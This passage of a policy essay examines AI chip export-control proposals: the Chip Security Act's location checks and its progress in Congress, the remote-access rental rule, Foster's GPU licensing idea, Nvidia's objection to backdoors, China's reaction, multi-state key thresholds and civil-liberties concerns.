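According to the text Rehman quotes, the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 instead requires the mechanism to show, as far as practicable, whether a chip has gone illegally to "destinations of concern". The Singapore company would not fail this test by moving a chip across town, and a timed reply that ruled out China might be enough to pass it.

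Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that the audits need only be periodic. An owner who knew the date could move evidence off-site before the auditors arrived, which is why nuclear inspectors visit at short notice. The owner could also borrow 1,000 chips for the day to replace ones it had lost. Attestation would help here, because auditors could use it to verify the identity of every chip in the racks.

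An exporter that could choose between an audit, a free program and a new security processor would probably not choose the processor. The Act would therefore create little demand for purpose-built hardware unless Commerce made the incentives generous or required such hardware in the second stage.

### Where the bill stands

The committee's vote was 42 to 0, but the bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A month later, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that the Senate might add to the defence bill (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip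 Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. His committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the same day. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling Scott's endorsement significant.

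Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, urged the Senate to pass the export-control measures without delay, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Banks named a bill called SI Overwatch and said the package included legislation from three other senators. One of them, Tom Cotton, introduced the Senate's version of the Chip Security Act, so Banks may have meant that bill too.

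Congress had not passed the package when IANS reported on 7 December. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it has not passed the Chip Security Act by then, either in the final defence bill or separately, the Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Banks also cited public opinion. In a Ronald Reagan Institute survey published on 3 December, 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. This is weak evidence of support for tracking, since a person could favor those limits without wanting a monitoring device in chips sold to everyone else.

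### Rules about who rents the chips

Location checks cannot stop companies from avoiding the export limits by renting restricted chips in a third country. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to prevent this, and it took effect four days later.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires an export licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also introduced the new licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale.

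Suppose a customer registered in Singapore, whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, rents 2,000 of the Singapore company's 10,000 chips. Every chip would pass its location check. Attestation could show which software the customer ran, and a meter could show how much computing it used, but neither could show who owned the customer. Someone would have to check company registers, contracts and payments to find that out.

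Once someone had done that, the chips could supply useful evidence. The data centre could give each approved customer a key, and software inside a TEE could record which key started each job. Over 90 days, at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, those 2,000 chips would perform about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A trustworthy meter would help a regulator decide whether a customer's use was "significant" and show whether the recorded jobs accounted for all the chips' work. But commercial confidential computing alone could make misuse harder to notice, because it hides the customer's activity from the data centre.

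At the Senate hearing, Huang said it was difficult to know who uses chips that Nvidia's customers rent out, "because obviously they're not my customers". He also acknowledged smuggling further down the supply chain, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Nvidia now says it is applying the remote access rule worldwide and supports writing it into law, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* reports (Stanciuc, 2026). The company has also asked lawmakers and the administration to limit the types and numbers of chips sold to "countries of concern".

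### A licence to run a chip

Representative Bill Foster wants to go further than either the Act or the remote access rule. In May 2025, he told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop them from starting up without a valid export licence. The Chip Security Act contains a version of the tracking provision. Foster now intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect.

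If "connect" meant connecting to the internet, an owner could train a model on an isolated cluster without a licence. If it meant connecting to other chips, an unlicensed GPU would be of little use in a large training run.

*Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) describes a design that combines expiring licences with circuits that prove a chip's location. Trusted devices, which Foster calls sentinel modules, would send the chips cryptographic challenges. Firmware could probably provide a weaker version on some existing chips, but Foster emphasises enforcement by hardware, which is closer to the purpose-built route.

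Foreign buyers would have more reason to object to this bill than to the Chip Security Act, because an expired licence could shut down the Singapore company's business, whereas a failed location check might lead to an inspection. Foster has also called for international cooperation on GPU licensing, which might reassure buyers if their own governments had a say in who got a licence.

### The backdoor argument

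The best-known case against building controls into chips is Nvidia's August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* In it, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in way to control a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because an attacker who found it could use it too, and a flaw in the hardware might be impossible to repair. He also argued that one flaw could affect hospitals, banks and many other organisations, since they all rely on the same chips, and that customers abroad would stop trusting American technology.

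Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip. The US government proposed it in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials recover the keys. Researchers found flaws, few people bought it, and the government abandoned it.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act can reply that a location check is not a backdoor in this sense, because it does not let the landmark read the owner's data or stop the chip. The July 2025 House draft also stated that it did not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a block on use in certain places, or anything that would weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

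This is a good answer for location checks, but the wording gives buyers limited protection because it states only that the Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, without banning Commerce from requiring one. Commerce might try to require one under other powers, and Congress could pass a bill like Foster's.

The danger depends mostly on what someone could do after taking control of the system that checks the chips.

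| Mechanism | What an attacker in control of the system could do | Does it need new hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | Learn roughly where the chips are | No |
| Monitoring software | See how busy the chips are, or attack the server through a false update | No |
| Attestation certificates | Revoke them, so customers who insist on attestation reject the chips | No |
| Usage licences | Refuse renewals until the chips stop | Perhaps not, if a firmware update is secure enough |
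| Guarantee processor with changeable rules | Impose new rules or stop the chips | Yes |

Reber's objection applies most strongly to usage licences and guarantee processors, because these can stop a chip from running. So it counts more against the purpose-built route, which people mainly propose for enforcement. The objection would still apply to a licence added by firmware, but it would apply much less to a guarantee processor that only signed reports.

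The repurposed route has a different weakness in its secrecy. Nvidia's GPUs accept only firmware signed with Nvidia's key, and outsiders cannot read most of the code. Even if no new law passes, buyers already have some reason to fear that Washington could order Nvidia to add a kill switch. A buyer could refuse a suspicious update, but might then lose support or fail attestation. Publishing the guarantee processor's design would let buyers look for hidden controls, though they would still have to check that the factory followed the design.

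Reber accepted features such as "find my phone" because they are optional and the user controls them. Fleet Intelligence met that standard while customers could choose whether to use it. Nvidia's later decision to require it for some cloud companies is harder to reconcile with Reber's post, although those companies still install the program themselves and can remove it.

### How China has responded

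On 31 July 2025, five days before Nvidia published the post, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors in the H20. Nvidia had designed that chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers to put tracking in advanced chips, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

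In the following weeks, according to press reports, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. In September they reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. By November they had reportedly told state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips.

China also wants its own chipmakers to win customers from Nvidia, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from fear of tracking. Letting Chinese experts inspect the chips might ease a real fear, but no design would satisfy officials who were mainly looking for a reason to favour domestic chips. A proposed tracking law, which Congress had not passed, was enough for Beijing to treat American chips as suspect.

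China's consent matters less for export controls, because the United States can track chips sold to Singapore or Malaysia without it. The United States does need buyers there to keep the checks running. Mollman and Feldman report that Huang told senators some customers and countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence. But a company that wants the best American chips may have little choice, and Singapore's government is already working with Washington on enforcement.

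### What a rival could accept

Rival governments would find it hard to agree to a treaty that relied on Nvidia's attestation, even if its cryptography worked perfectly, because Nvidia decides which certificates are valid and which firmware is correct. The US government could order Nvidia to revoke the certificates of every GPU in a rival's data centres. The GPUs would still run, but the rival could no longer prove what they were doing and might appear to have broken the treaty.

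The Chip Security Act would add to the suspicion. The first House version would have let the Commerce Department pursue any foreign policy goal it thought appropriate when choosing new mechanisms, and would have given Congress a yearly assessment of whether to add to or replace existing ones. A Chinese official reading that version would see no reason to expect that a chip sold with a location check would still have only that check in 2030.

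Some American politicians do not trust Nvidia either. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott asked whether such companies deserved trust "without perpetual oversight". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public about chip sales to China. A government that doubts Nvidia might want someone else to operate the landmarks and hold the keys, even for chips made in its own country.

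An open design would help with the fear of hidden controls, but the states would still have to agree on who could change the rules. Suppose *n* states each hold a key and a new rule needs *k* signatures. Any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can then block the rule by refusing to sign. For five states, the possibilities are:

| Signatures needed | States needed to approve a rule | States needed to block it |
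|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If the United States had two allies among the five states and China had one, requiring three signatures would let the American side change the rules alone. If four were required, China and its ally could block any change by both refusing to sign.

The states could require four signatures to change the rules but, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, only one to renew a usage licence. Requiring four for renewals would be dangerous, because a blocked renewal stops the chips, while a blocked rule change leaves the old rule in force.

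A high threshold would also slow policy changes. Dalrymple wants to be able to change policies every ten minutes in an emergency, and four governments are unlikely to agree that quickly unless they have decided in advance what to do.

The larger obstacle may be that the United States would have to give up sole control over the rules on American chips. Scott said at the hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", which suggests little support for giving Beijing a signature on those rules. A treaty might instead start with outside checks like Cankaya's, which don't require a chip that both sides trust. Meanwhile, the two governments could jointly develop an open guarantee processor and decide later whether to rely on it.

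### The civil-liberties objection

A jointly controlled chip could still be bad for the people who use it. Governance hardware can be used to monitor a computer's owner or block the owner's instructions, and two governments that distrust each other might both want that power over their own citizens.

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, raised a similar objection to attestation in 2003. He feared that companies would refuse to deal with people whose computers ran software the companies disliked. Schoen proposed an override that would let owners make their computers report different software from what they were running. This would not work for AI chip governance, because the owner is the party that might want to deceive the verifier.

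Hardware that enforces rules carries more risk than hardware that only keeps records. Most people use AI models that run in large data centres, so whoever controlled the licences for those chips could cut off the AI provider of a political opponent or a whole country. Records alone could still help a government put pressure on people. In the 2025 talk, Foster also proposed secure digital IDs for Americans as a separate priority, but a critic might worry that a future government would connect records of people with records of chips.

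The best answer is to limit the hardware to very large computing jobs and have it report only what the rule requires. The July draft from the House of Representatives did not direct Commerce to cover chips that companies do not market for AI data centres. A treaty could also exempt small clusters. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, one eight-GPU server would need almost ten years to reach the strict treaty threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

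Purpose-built hardware could protect privacy better than current tools. Fleet Intelligence normally sends Nvidia detailed readings on how an owner uses its chips, whereas a guarantee processor could confirm only that a training run stayed under a limit. If the hardware could only report and not disable chips, a court could also examine the evidence before anyone lost access to their chips.

But the exemption for small users may not last. If algorithms keep becoming six times more efficient each year and regulators lower the threshold to match, in two years the same eight-GPU server would reach the lower threshold in about 100 days. Regulators would have to choose between monitoring much smaller owners and letting them train models that the treaty once restricted.
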